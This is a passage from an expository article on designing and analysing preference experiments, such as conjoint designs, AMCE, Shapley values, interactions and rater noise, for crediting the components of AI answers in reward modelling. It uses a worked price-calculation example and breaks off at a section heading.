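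Researchers who use such a fraction must assume that interactions are small compared with main effects, which the US standards agency NIST calls the sparsity-of-effects assumption in *Confounding (also called aliasing)*. Larger designs can make the mixing less harmful. The usual quarter-fraction for six components needs 16 outputs instead of 64, and it mixes main effects with interactions among three components, which are often small. Some two-component interactions still can't be separated from each other. Another disadvantage of the half-fraction for three components is that it contains no minimal pairs, because any two of its outputs differ in two components.

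### The average marginal component effect

Survey researchers have had to solve much the same problem for people's choices between job candidates, products or politicians. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compare profiles whose attributes the researcher has set at random. Market researchers have used the technique since the early 1970s. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, connected it to the modern theory of causal inference and defined the measure that most political scientists now use, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For component $k$ of an output it is:

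$$\text{AMCE}_k = \sum_{z,\,y'} p(z,y')\,\big[\,P(y_{1,z} \succ y') - P(y_{0,z} \succ y')\,\big]$$

Here $y_{1,z}$ is an output that has the component, with its other components in state $z$. The output $y_{0,z}$ is the same but without the component, $y'$ is the opponent in the comparison, and $p(z,y')$ is the weight of each combination. The AMCE is the average change in an output's chance of winning when it gains the component. If raters give scores instead, average scores replace the probabilities and the formula no longer includes an opponent.

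Randomisation makes it possible to use the formula without collecting votes on every combination. In one of Hainmueller and colleagues' experiments, 311 people each chose between six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. The candidates had eight attributes, such as religion, income and military service, which allowed 186,624 profiles. Respondents saw at most 3,732 of them, or 2%. When the attributes vary independently, the researcher can take the share of wins among profiles that have an attribute and subtract the share among profiles that lack it. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that this works whether or not people's preferences are additive.

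When values are additive and raters give scores, the AMCE equals the component's value. For Rater 1, adding the correct method raises the score by 1.0 whatever the other components are, so its AMCE is 1.0. With votes, the AMCE is in percentage points. If each of the eight outputs is equally likely to be paired with any of the eight, including a copy of itself, the AMCEs for Rater 1 are 21 points for the method, 17 for warmth and 12 for the example. These are roughly proportional to the underlying values, but they also depend on the opponents, because a correct method changes more votes in an even contest than against an opponent so weak that the output would have won anyway.

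Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a version for preference pairs that avoids this dependence. They compare each output that has the component with an otherwise identical output that lacks it (a minimal pair), then average the win rates over the states of the other components. For Rater 1, the output with the correct method wins 73% of the time in all four pairs, so the log-odds are again 1.0.

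Hainmueller and colleagues' estimate rests on three assumptions. The first is that earlier comparisons don't affect later ones. Hybrids can easily violate this, because a student who has just read "Divide by 0.8" in one hybrid may then notice that "Add the 20% back on" is wrong in another. Researchers can check for this by comparing each rater's first choice with the later ones. If they differ, researchers can use only the first choices or give each rater a single comparison, but each vote then costs more. The second assumption is that it doesn't matter which output appears on the left, which researchers can test by comparing choices across positions. The third is that the researcher randomises the components and gives every combination under study some chance of appearing.

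The last requirement is hard to meet when some combinations make no sense. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists without a college education and averaged effects only over profiles in which both versions of an attribute were possible. The shirt answer has the same problem, because its coat calculation can't be combined with the correct method without being changed. A researcher who excludes that combination can measure the method's effect only in answers without the coat calculation.

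The weights $p(z,y')$ are also a choice. Equal weights for all eight outputs count a curt, wrong answer without an example as heavily as one that a good model might write. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that researchers could use real-world frequencies instead, which here would mean weighting each output by how often the policy produces it. If values are additive, the weights don't affect the scores.

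### Dividing a preference with the Shapley value

The AMCE measures a component's average effect across many outputs. A researcher may instead want to explain one preference, such as Rater 1's preference for B over A by 0.4, by dividing exactly that amount among the components. The Shapley value does this. Lloyd Shapley introduced it to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game.

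Let $N$ be the set of $n$ components. Let $v(S)$ be the value of the hybrid that takes the components in $S$ from B and the rest from A, minus the value of A. Then $v$ is zero if nothing comes from B and 0.4 if everything does. In the form given by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, the credit of component $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} |S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!\,\big[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

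The formula is equivalent to turning A into B by importing B's components one at a time and recording how much the value changes at each step. In the order method, tone, example, the value goes from 1.0 to 0, then to 0.8 and finally to 1.4. Each component's credit is the average change it causes across all six possible orders. B's method receives −1.0, its warm tone 0.8 and its worked example 0.6, which add up to B's lead over A of 0.4.

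Jackson and colleagues state that this is the only way of dividing the whole amount that satisfies three axioms, to which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* adds the requirement of dividing the whole amount as an axiom of its own, called efficiency. For components of an answer, the axioms mean the following:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the difference in value between the two answers.
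- *Symmetry*: two components that make the same difference in every hybrid receive the same credit.
- *Dummy player*: a component that never changes the value of any hybrid receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if two raters' scores are added together, each component's credit is the sum of its credits from the two raters.

The axioms apply to whatever scale $v$ uses. If a researcher put win rates into the formula instead of values, the credits would add up to a difference in win rates. Parts would also appear to interact even for a rater whose values are additive, because probabilities flatten near 0 and 100%. Using log-odds avoids this under the Bradley–Terry model.

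Each component has four minimal pairs, and the Shapley value and the AMCE are both weighted averages of the differences in those pairs. If hybrids are scored and all are equally likely, the AMCE gives each pair a weight of 1/4. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to the pair in which the component enters first, 1/3 to the pair in which it enters last, and 1/6 to each of the other two. The choice of weights matters only when the value of one component depends on another. If values are additive, all four differences are the same, so any weights that sum to one give the component's value. B's method has a Shapley value of −1.0 and a correct method has an AMCE of +1.0, but the signs differ only because the first measures a change from right to wrong and the second a change from wrong to right.

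Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every hybrid. A reward model can score a thousand hybrids quickly, which is why training methods such as SCAR can use Shapley values to divide a reward among parts of a text. Human raters would take too long to score that many, so a researcher working with people would have to sample a few of the possible orders and accept some extra error.

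### Why every relevant combination has to occur

Developers could try to apply these measures to existing preference data, without building any hybrids. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the assumptions this would require. They treat the prompt and its two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. But while thousands of patients in a trial receive the same drug, almost every pair of texts in preference data is unique, and often only one person judges it, so there are no groups of identical cases to average over.

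Their solution is to describe texts by latent features, properties such as correctness or tone that the data do not record but that determine how much a rater likes an answer. If two pairs of answers have the same features, the choices about one pair are evidence about the other. This requires that the features include everything that affects the reward. It also requires what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call latent positivity, or overlap when it applies separately to each kind of rater:

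$$0 < P(c, z, z') < 1 \quad\text{for every } c, z, z'$$

Here $c$ stands for the features of the prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ for the features of the two answers. Every combination of these features must have some chance of occurring. A dataset in which every warm answer has a worked example fails this condition, because "warm without an example" has probability zero. Building a hybrid by deleting the example from B creates the missing combination.

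The condition includes the prompt because the value of an answer's features can depend on features of the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness: a summary should be more concise than creative writing. Minimal pairs built only from summaries would therefore give the wrong credit for conciseness in stories.

Even when every combination occurs, some may be rare. To learn how a rater weighs two qualities, a researcher needs pairs in which each answer is better than the other on one quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, when differences in the two qualities are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the share of such pairs is $\frac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. It is 50% for uncorrelated qualities and 14% at a correlation of 0.9. In UltraFeedback, the dataset they used for experiments on correlated qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following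 have a correlation of 0.63, which would give 28%. A researcher who designs the pairs can choose any share.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that full overlap is sufficient but not always necessary. If component values are additive, three well-chosen pairs are enough to determine the values of three components. The weaker the assumptions about how components combine, the more combinations have to appear.

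Minimal pairs also reduce the need to list every feature that matters. If B and its edited version share all their other words, an unlisted property such as grammar quality is the same in both and cancels out. But an unlisted property can still alter how much the tested component is worth, and an edit can still change more than intended.

Credit computed from hybrids can still be biased if raters' preferences are related to which prompts they see. Chat services often ask people to choose between answers to their own questions. Medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and may also like technical answers more, so the data could exaggerate how much people in general like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version of this with two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all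 three reward models they trained were slightly under 55% accurate at predicting each group's choices on the other group's prompts, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose as the mix of prompts became more even. A researcher can prevent this kind of error by assigning hybrids to raters at random.

### The cost in ratings and where to spend them

The number of possible hybrids grows exponentially with the number of components:

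| Components | Outputs in a one-at-a-time design | All possible outputs | All minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 192 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

With three source answers instead of two, ten components would allow 59,049 outputs instead of 1,024, but the number of ratings does not have to grow as fast. A researcher who wants only main effects can rate a random or fractional selection of the outputs, and the precision of each effect depends on the total number of ratings. Estimating each minimal pair separately takes far more votes. With two source answers and ten components, there are 5,120 pairs, so a hundred votes per pair would take 512,000 votes for answers to a single prompt. Narrowing the error also quickly increases the number of votes needed. Measuring Rater 1's value for a correct method to within 0.1 in either direction would take about 2,000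 votes on one pair.

Statisticians have methods for choosing the comparisons that yield the most information per vote. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes D-optimal design as particularly popular in research on preference data. It represents each comparison as a list $x$ that contains 1 for a component only the first output has, −1 for a component only the second has, and 0 for any component on which they agree. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a D-optimal design as the distribution of effort $\pi$ that maximises:

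$$\ln\det\Big(\sum_x \pi(x)\,x x^{\top}\Big)$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of uncertainty around the estimated values.

In the example, this criterion favors comparing opposites, which are outputs that differ in all three components, over minimal pairs. Dividing the votes equally among the four pairs of opposites gives a determinant of 1, the highest possible, while dividing them equally among three minimal pairs, one per component, gives 1/27. Each vote between opposites provides information about all three values at once, which is also why a factorial design is more precise than changing one component at a time. The formula treats all votes as equally informative, although a lopsided contest reveals less than a close one. With a correction for this, the standard error of Rater 1's value for a correct method would be about 0.15 after 300 votes on opposites and 0.23 after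 300 votes on minimal pairs.

That advantage depends on values being additive and on the researcher knowing everything that differs between the outputs. A and B are themselves opposites, and two complete answers from real models would also differ in many ways that nobody had coded. Minimal pairs need more votes but rely on fewer assumptions. A researcher could use opposites for most of the votes and a few minimal pairs in different surroundings to check whether the estimates agree.

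How close the vote between two hybrids will be depends on the values the experiment is meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey, notes that optimal-design methods in this field often rely on local approximations to the reward model for reasons like this. It also describes sequential methods, which use the votes so far to choose the next comparison, and a method that chooses the annotators as well. Precise credit may not be the right target, since an error in a component's value does little harm if it never changes which answer the policy writes. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore selects comparisons by a criterion tied to the trained policy's performance.

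A related approach builds new options during the experiment. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) presents an algorithm that does this for products with many configurable parts, such as computers or travel plans. The algorithm shows the user a few configurations, raises the weights of the features in the chosen one relative to the average of the others, and uses the updated weights to build the next set. If the user's values are a weighted sum of features and the user picks better options more often, the average gap between the best option shown and the best possible one provably shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The method looks for a configuration the user likes, so it may never learn the value of components that appear only in poor ones.

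Researchers can also save votes by stopping early, but checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false findings. Molitor and colleagues avoid this with a running measure of evidence whose expected value never exceeds 1 if a component has no effect. In that case, the probability that the measure ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a researcher can check it after each respondent and stop once it reaches 20. In common conjoint settings, their method often stopped early more than half the time and saved over a quarter of the sample on average.

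Replacing people with language models would save much more. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) had models answer six published conjoint studies as the original respondents. The models sometimes reproduced the direction of an effect but were poor at matching its size, even though the published results may have been in their training data. The study used older and cheaper models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current ones may do better. Errors in size matter for credit because simulated raters who overstated the value of warmth by half would rank it above a correct method, unlike Rater 1.

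## When the value of one component depends on another

For Raters 1 and 2, a worked example was worth the same whatever else the answer contained. Real students may judge differently. An example that applies a correct method to a second price shows how to use it, while an example that applies a wrong method, like answer B's coat, rehearses the mistake. Suppose that for Rater 3 a worked example adds 0.6 to an answer with a correct method and subtracts 0.4 from an answer with a wrong one. With the tone held fixed, there are four possible answers:

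| | No worked example | Worked example | Value of adding the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct method | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Value of correcting the method | +1.0 | +2.0 | |

An interaction is a case in which the value of one component depends on the state of another. Its size is the difference between the two values in the last column, which is also the difference between the two values in the last row:

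$$I = v_{11} - v_{10} - v_{01} + v_{00} = 1.6 - 1.0 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0$$

The first subscript is 1 if the method is correct, and the second is 1 if the answer has a worked example. If the values were additive, $I$ would be zero. Here, adding an example raises the value of an answer by 0.6 if its method is correct and lowers it by 0.4 if its method is wrong. A researcher who measured only one of these effects could not predict even the sign of the other.

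### What an average credit leaves out

The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the components can enter. The method adds 1.0 if it enters first and 2.0 if it enters second, so its credit is 1.5. The example adds −0.4 if it enters first and 0.6 if it enters second, so its credit is 0.1. The credits add up to 1.6, the total gain from including both, because each component receives its value alone plus half of the interaction. With scores and equal weights, the average marginal component effects are also 1.5 and 0.1.

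The credit of 0.1 for a worked example is an average that no individual answer gains, and it is a poor guide to what the policy should write. Suppose the policy gets the method right half the time. Its answers are worth 0.5 on average if it never includes an example and 0.6 if it always does, and the credit is the difference between the two. Including an example only when the method is correct would raise the average to 0.8, but a single number for the example can't represent that rule.

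The average effect of an example also changes with the policy. If a share $q$ of the policy's answers use a correct method, the marginal effect of an example is $0.6q - 0.4(1-q) = q - 0.4$. This is −0.3 for a policy that uses a correct method 10% of the time, zero at 40% and 0.5 at 90%. In *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, Egami and Imai (2019) acknowledge that such averages "may be of little use" for finding the best combination, and note that researchers with that goal usually estimate the effects of specific combinations.

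### Fatal errors, diminishing returns and clashing styles

An answer's other merits may count only if its method is correct. A rater might value warmth at 0.8 in a correct answer and at nothing in a wrong one. Egami and Imai found a similar pattern among voters when they reanalysed an experiment by the political scientist Elizabeth Carlson. In it, 547 people from Ugandan villages each saw three pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. Sharing the voter's ethnicity raised a candidate's support by 5.3 percentage points on average, but the gain was 10.7 points for a member of parliament with a good record and almost nothing for one without. Promising better education instead of jobs raised support by 2.3 points on average, but did nothing for a member of parliament without a good record.

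With diminishing returns, each component helps, but it helps less when the other is already present. If a first worked example adds 0.6 to the value of a correct answer and a second adds 0.2, the interaction between them is −0.4. A reward model that had learned the value of one example and multiplied it by the number of examples would give an answer with ten examples a bonus of 6.0.

Two components can also be good separately and bad together. A joke or an expression of sympathy might each improve a reply to someone whose flight was cancelled, but a reply with both could seem insincere. Suppose a reply with either one alone is worth 0.5, a reply with both is worth −0.5, and a reply with neither is worth 0. The joke then adds 0.5 to a reply without sympathy and subtracts 1.0 from a reply with it, so its marginal effect, the average of the two, is −0.25. The same is true of sympathy. The additive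 model that best fits the four values therefore ranks the reply with neither component first, although a reply with either one alone is better.

The value of a component can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the effect of a prompt is rarely additive, and give the example that summaries should be more concise than creative writing. In their formula, the reward depends on the squared distance between an answer's conciseness and the ideal level for the task. Suppose the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 8 for summaries and 3 for stories, and the penalty equals the squared distance. Raising conciseness from 5 to 6 then improves a summary by 5 points and worsens a story by 5. Their argument rests on plausibility, not on their experiment on correlated qualities, which used an additive simulated reward.

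### When separate values can be added

Decision theorists have studied when people's preferences allow each component to have a value of its own. The least demanding condition is preferential independence. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define it as follows:

$$x_1y_1 \succeq x_2y_1 \iff x_1y_2 \succeq x_2y_2 \quad\text{for all } x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two settings of one component, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two settings of everything else, and $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". The condition requires that a change to the component that improves the answer under one setting of everything else also improves it under every other. The method satisfies this condition for Rater 3, who prefers a correct method to a wrong one with or without an example, but the worked example does not.

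Preferential independence concerns only the direction of a preference. Even if a rater prefers correct answers to wrong ones when tone is the same, and warm answers to curt ones when correctness is the same, it doesn't follow that they prefer a correct, curt answer to a warm, wrong one. Comparing those two requires weights, and additive weights require stronger conditions.

Duncan Luce and John Tukey set out such conditions in 1964 in their theory of conjoint measurement, to which conjoint experiments trace their history. The theory concerns whether, given only a ranking of combinations, each component can be assigned a number so that the sums reproduce the ranking. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* restates this as whether the interaction can be removed by a monotonic rescaling, which may stretch or compress the values but never changes their order. For example, mass and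 speed interact in kinetic energy, because extra speed adds more energy to a heavy object than to a light one. But energy is proportional to mass times speed squared, so taking its logarithm removes the interaction, giving the sum of one term for mass and another for speed.

The most informative of Luce and Tukey's conditions is double cancellation. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three explanations and $x$, $y$ and $z$ three tones:

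$$(a,x) \succeq (b,y)\ \text{ and }\ (b,z) \succeq (c,x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (a,z) \succeq (c,y)$$

Additive values imply this because the first two comparisons become $f(a)+g(x) \ge f(b)+g(y)$ and $f(b)+g(z) \ge f(c)+g(x)$. When we add them, $f(b)$ and $g(x)$ cancel, which leaves $f(a)+g(z) \ge f(c)+g(y)$. If a rater's choices consistently violate this rule, no additive values can represent them on any scale. The full theory also includes some technical axioms that are often plausible.

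In a two-by-two table where each component always helps, some order-preserving rescaling will make the values additive, so mild diminishing returns need not be a problem for ranking answers. No such rescaling works for Rater 3's preferences, because it cannot turn a loss of 0.4 into a gain. The values for the joke and the sympathy cannot be made additive this way either.

A reward model's scores can't be rescaled as freely as the theory allows. The Bradley–Terry formula ties differences in reward to win rates, so rescaling them to remove an interaction would make the predicted win rates wrong. A developer who only wants the highest-ranked answer could accept that, but in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy also depends on the size of the reward differences.

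### Writing down conditional preferences

When preferential independence fails, a person can state conditional preferences. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, represent these as a diagram. For each component, the person names the other components that affect which setting is better, and these become its parents in the diagram. The person then ranks the component's settings for every combination of its parents' settings, with everything else equal. In one example from Boutilier and colleagues, who introduced CP-nets, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetable.

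Rater 3's preferences have the same structure:

| Component | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Method | none | correct over wrong |
| Worked example | correct method | example over no example |
| Worked example | wrong method | no example over example |

These three statements are enough to rank all four answers in the first table. They also give the rule that an average credit misses. To find the best answer, the policy chooses the method first and then looks up what to do about the example. If it can't find a correct method, the same procedure leads to the best remaining answer, the one without an example. As *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes, finding the best combination is fast when the diagram has no loops. Deciding whether the network implies a preference between two given combinations can be much harder. That problem is NP-hard, so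 no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

CP-nets don't record how strong a preference is, which limits their use in training. Answer A is correct but curt and lacks an example, while answer B is wrong but warm and has one. If Rater 3 also states a preference for warmth over curtness, the network doesn't determine which answer is better, because A is better on method and B is better on tone. A reward model has to compare such answers all the time. A CP-net may be more useful for planning an experiment, since its diagram shows which components a researcher needs to vary together.

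### A zero average can hide a real effect

Researchers who run conjoint experiments often conclude from a small marginal effect that an attribute doesn't matter, as Hainmueller and colleagues did for the income of imaginary presidential candidates. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, point out that this inference is invalid even when the estimate is precise, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. For Rater 3, including a worked example has no marginal effect when 40% of answers are correct, even though it always changes an answer's value by at least 0.4.

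Ham and colleagues propose a conditional randomization test of whether an attribute matters in any way. The researcher first fits a model that can include interactions and computes a statistic that grows with every effect involving the attribute. The researcher then redraws the attribute at random by the rules of the original experiment, keeping all the votes and other attributes fixed, and computes the statistic again. After many redraws, the p-value is roughly the share of redraws with a statistic at least as large as the real one. If the attribute is irrelevant, the real data are one more random draw, so the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen level even if the model is wrong.

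They applied it to an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each chose between five pairs of imaginary immigrants. The test of the marginal effect found no significant difference between immigrants from Mexico and from Europe (p = 0.27), while the new test did (p = 0.042). Much of this improvement did not come from interactions, because a version of the new test without them gave p = 0.082. The two tests differed more on the gender of candidates for Congress, where the marginal test gave a p-value of about 0.9 and the new one a value below 0.03. The new test's p-value rose to 0.15 when the model contained only one interaction, between gender and party. The two largest interactions also involved the voter's own party or interest in politics, so effects cancelled out in the average partly because voters disagreed.

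Disagreement among raters can matter as much as interaction between components. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, sorted respondents to the same immigration experiment into groups with similar patterns of choice. Across all respondents, Iraq was the only country of origin with a clear average effect. But one group, with relatively high prejudice, appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries more generally. Similarly, if half the raters liked worked examples and the other half disliked them just as much, any method would give worked examples an average credit of zero, and a researcher would need several votes from each rater to find out why.

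A researcher could run the randomization test on hybrids by holding the votes fixed and randomly reassigning which outputs had a worked example. A significant result would show only that the example affects votes in some way. The researcher would still need to estimate its value separately for correct and wrong answers.

### Estimating interactions

Statisticians usually call the number $I$ the interaction effect. Its value depends on which answer is used as the baseline, which is inconvenient when researchers want to know which combinations are special. If the baseline is the answer with neither component, $I$ is 1.0 for the answer with both. If the baseline is the wrong answer with an example, $I$ is −1.0 for the correct answer without one. This is easy to keep track of when each component has only two settings. But a tone can be warm, neutral, formal or playful, and none of these is a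 natural baseline, so the relative sizes of the interactions depend on an arbitrary choice.

Egami and Imai avoid this with the average marginal interaction effect (AMIE), which is what remains of a combination's value after subtracting the marginal effects:

$$\text{AMIE}(a,b) = \tau(a,b) - \psi(a) - \psi(b)$$

The combination's advantage over a baseline answer is $\tau(a,b)$, and $\psi(a)$ and $\psi(b)$ are the marginal effects of its two components, measured from the same baseline. For Rater 3, with equal weights and the answer with neither component as the baseline:

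| Answer | Advantage over baseline | Sum of marginal effects | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method only | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Worked example only | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the marginal effects of 1.5 and 0.1 already contain the whole interaction, half in each. The interaction is visible in the other two rows, where the answers fall 0.5 short of what the marginal effects predict. Egami and Imai prove that all the AMIEs are zero if and only if all the conventional interactions are zero, so a researcher has to check every AMIE before ruling out interactions. They also prove that the difference between any two AMIEs stays the same when the baseline changes. That difference does change with the weights, as marginal effects do.

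To estimate these effects, a researcher can compare average ratings or fit a regression with a term for each component and each combination. Both methods need more data to estimate interactions than main effects. With $N$ ratings split equally among four answers, and an error variance of $s^2$ per rating, the estimated marginal effect of a component has variance $4s^2/N$. The estimate of $I$ has variance $16s^2/N$, so estimating $I$ to the same precision takes four times as many ratings. An interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times as many ratings to detect with the same reliability.

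There are also many possible interactions. Ten components form 45 pairs and 968 larger groups. The immigration experiment had only nine attributes, but these allowed more than 1.4 million profiles, Goplerud and colleagues calculate. Researchers therefore leave some interactions out and shrink the estimates of others towards zero. Egami and Imai ignored all interactions among three or more attributes in the Ugandan data.

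How a model shrinks its estimates affects which interactions a study can find. In their test, Ham and colleagues use a model that keeps each interaction smaller than the main effects of its components, and sets it to zero if those main effects are zero. This works well if strong interactions occur mostly among components that matter on average. It would miss the preference of a rater who only wants the opening and closing of an answer to match, both formal or both casual, because neither component has any effect on average. Egami and Imai instead shrink main effects and interactions jointly, partly because many social scientists believe that interactions can be large even where marginal effects are small.

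Interactions with the prompt need extra care. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) warns that analysing a context as if it were another randomised attribute violates the random assignment that conjoint analysis depends on. If users wrote their own prompts, brevity could be valued differently in summaries and stories because different people ask for them, rather than because the tasks differ.

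### The case for additive models, and how to test them

An additive model of ten components has ten weights, while a model that allows every interaction needs 1,023 numbers to describe how the 1,024 possible outputs differ. With few ratings, the simpler model can be more accurate even though it is wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a worked example is worth in a correct answer. The direct estimate uses only the correct answers, which are half of the $N$ ratings, and has variance $8s^2/N$. The additive estimate uses all of the ratings and has variance $4s^2/N$, but it is off by half the interaction. Its expected squared error is smaller when:

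$$\frac{I^2}{4} + \frac{4s^2}{N} < \frac{8s^2}{N} \quad\iff\quad |I| < \frac{4s}{\sqrt N}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated interaction, so the additive estimate is better as long as the interaction is smaller than that error. If $s$ is 1 and there are a hundred ratings, interactions below 0.4 are better ignored. Rater 3's interaction of 1.0 is worth modelling once there are at least 17 ratings.

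Ham and colleagues show that adding all two-way interactions to an ordinary logistic regression can easily make its p-values invalid, even when the model is correct. Their own test avoids this problem. In simulations with 3,000 respondents, it was about three percentage points less likely than the marginal test to detect a real effect when there were no interactions, but about 20 points more likely when interactions accounted for about 30% of the variation.

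Additive models work best for small changes. Suppose correctness $m$ and the example's prominence $e$ can each range from 0 to 1, and Rater 3's value is $1.0m - 0.4e + 1.0me$. If an edit raises both by 0.1, the interaction adds only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ to the sum of the separate effects. The weights are valid only near the starting answer, because making the example more prominent lowers the value when $m$ is below 0.4 and raises it when $m$ is above 0.4. Similarly, a marginal effect estimated from the policy's own answers stays accurate if training changes their mix only slightly. If the share of correct methods rises from 40% to 90%, the value of an example rises from zero to 0.5, and the developer needs new ratings. However, a fatal error is rarely a small change, because a method that is nearly right can still give the wrong price.

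The most direct test of additivity is to measure one component in two settings. For Rater 3, adding an example wins 65% of votes when the method is correct and 40% when it is wrong. These convert to log-odds of 0.6 and −0.4, and their difference, 1.0, is the interaction. With a hundred votes on each pair, its standard error is about 0.3, small enough to detect an interaction of this size. Detecting one of 0.3 would take more than 350 votes on each pair. The same design could check RATE's assumption that accidental changes such as typos don't interact with the property under study.

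With many components, testing every pair this way would take too many votes. A researcher can instead fit an additive model to votes on some hybrids and use it to predict the votes on combinations left out of the fit. The most useful combinations are those for which an additive model and a model with interactions make different predictions. For example, when a wrong answer with an example is compared to the same answer without it, an additive credit of 0.1 for the example predicts that the version with the example wins 52% of the time, but Rater 3 would choose it only 40% of the time. A hundred votes on that pair would usually be enough to show the error.

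Faulty hybrids can produce an interaction that doesn't reflect anyone's preferences. An example written for the correct method contradicts an answer that recommends the wrong one, so the example could seem less valuable in wrong answers only because of how the researcher built them. Rewriting the example to match the recommended method removes the contradiction but changes the component being tested, because the experiment then measures the value of illustrating the recommended method, whether or not that method is correct.

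## Whether raters can judge one component at a time

The calculations so far assume that a vote on two outputs reflects the difference the researcher wants to measure. A researcher can direct a rater's judgement to one component in two ways. The first, per-aspect annotation, is to show ordinary outputs and ask about a single aspect, such as which of answers A and B uses the better method for finding the shirt's original price. The rater then has to ignore B's warm tone and worked example. The second is to show a minimal pair, such as B and the hybrid that replaces B's method with A's, and ask which one the rater prefers. If the pair is well built, both outputs have the same tone and example, so the rater doesn't have to ignore anything.

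The two questions also measure different things. Raters 1 and 2 should both answer that A has the better method. But a correct method is worth 1.0 to Rater 1 and only 0.2 to Rater 2, and that difference appears only when they choose between versions. A per-aspect judgement shows which output has more of a quality, but turning it into credit takes a further step, usually applying a set of weights.

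### How much isolation could help

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. Weighing three differences against each other is probably harder than weighing one, so a simple alternative lets the noise grow with the number of components that differ. Suppose that a rater's impression of the difference in value contains a normally distributed error with a variance of 0.25, plus 0.25 for each differing component. The probability that a vote matches the rater's true ranking is then:

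$$P(\text{match}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25\,m}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the true difference in value, $m$ is the number of components that differ, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The two constants are invented for illustration. For Rater 1, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Components that differ | Difference in value | Noise variance | Votes that match the true ranking |
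|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 66% |
| B with the correct method, against B | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 92% |
| B, against B without its warmth | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 87% |
| B, against B without its example | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% |
| An answer with all three merits, against one with none | 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 99% |

The method-only pair is much more reliable than the comparison of A and B, mainly because it removes two merits that favour the other answer. Even if its noise variance stayed at 1.0, 84% of votes would match. Isolation helps most when merits conflict. When all three favour the same answer, as in the last row, the rater hardly ever gets it wrong despite weighing three differences.

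Isolating a component doesn't help with every component or every question. Rater 2's votes on the method-only pair would match the true ranking just 61% of the time, compared with 66% for A and B, because this rater hardly cares about the method. A nearly even vote is still useful for assigning credit, since it correctly indicates a small value. But isolation is worse if the researcher only wants to know which of A and B Rater 1 prefers. If the rater gave a noisy number for each of the three minimal pairs and the researcher added them up, the total would have a noise variance of 1.5 and the right sign 63% of the time. A single direct comparison would be right slightly more often, and it takes one judgement instead of three.

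Uneven noise can also look like an interaction. If a researcher converted the three one-component win rates into values with the Bradley–Terry formula and added them, the sum would predict that B beats A 70% of the time. In this model, B wins 66% of the time, even though the rater's values are additive. A researcher who finds such a gap should check whether raters are less consistent on pairs with more differences, for example by showing some pairs twice.

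*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on designing human evaluations, cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of the scale were less stable than extreme ones. The paper also cites studies in which mentally demanding tasks lowered agreement among raters. This supports the idea that harder comparisons are noisier, but not the particular constants above.

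### Asking people about one kind of error

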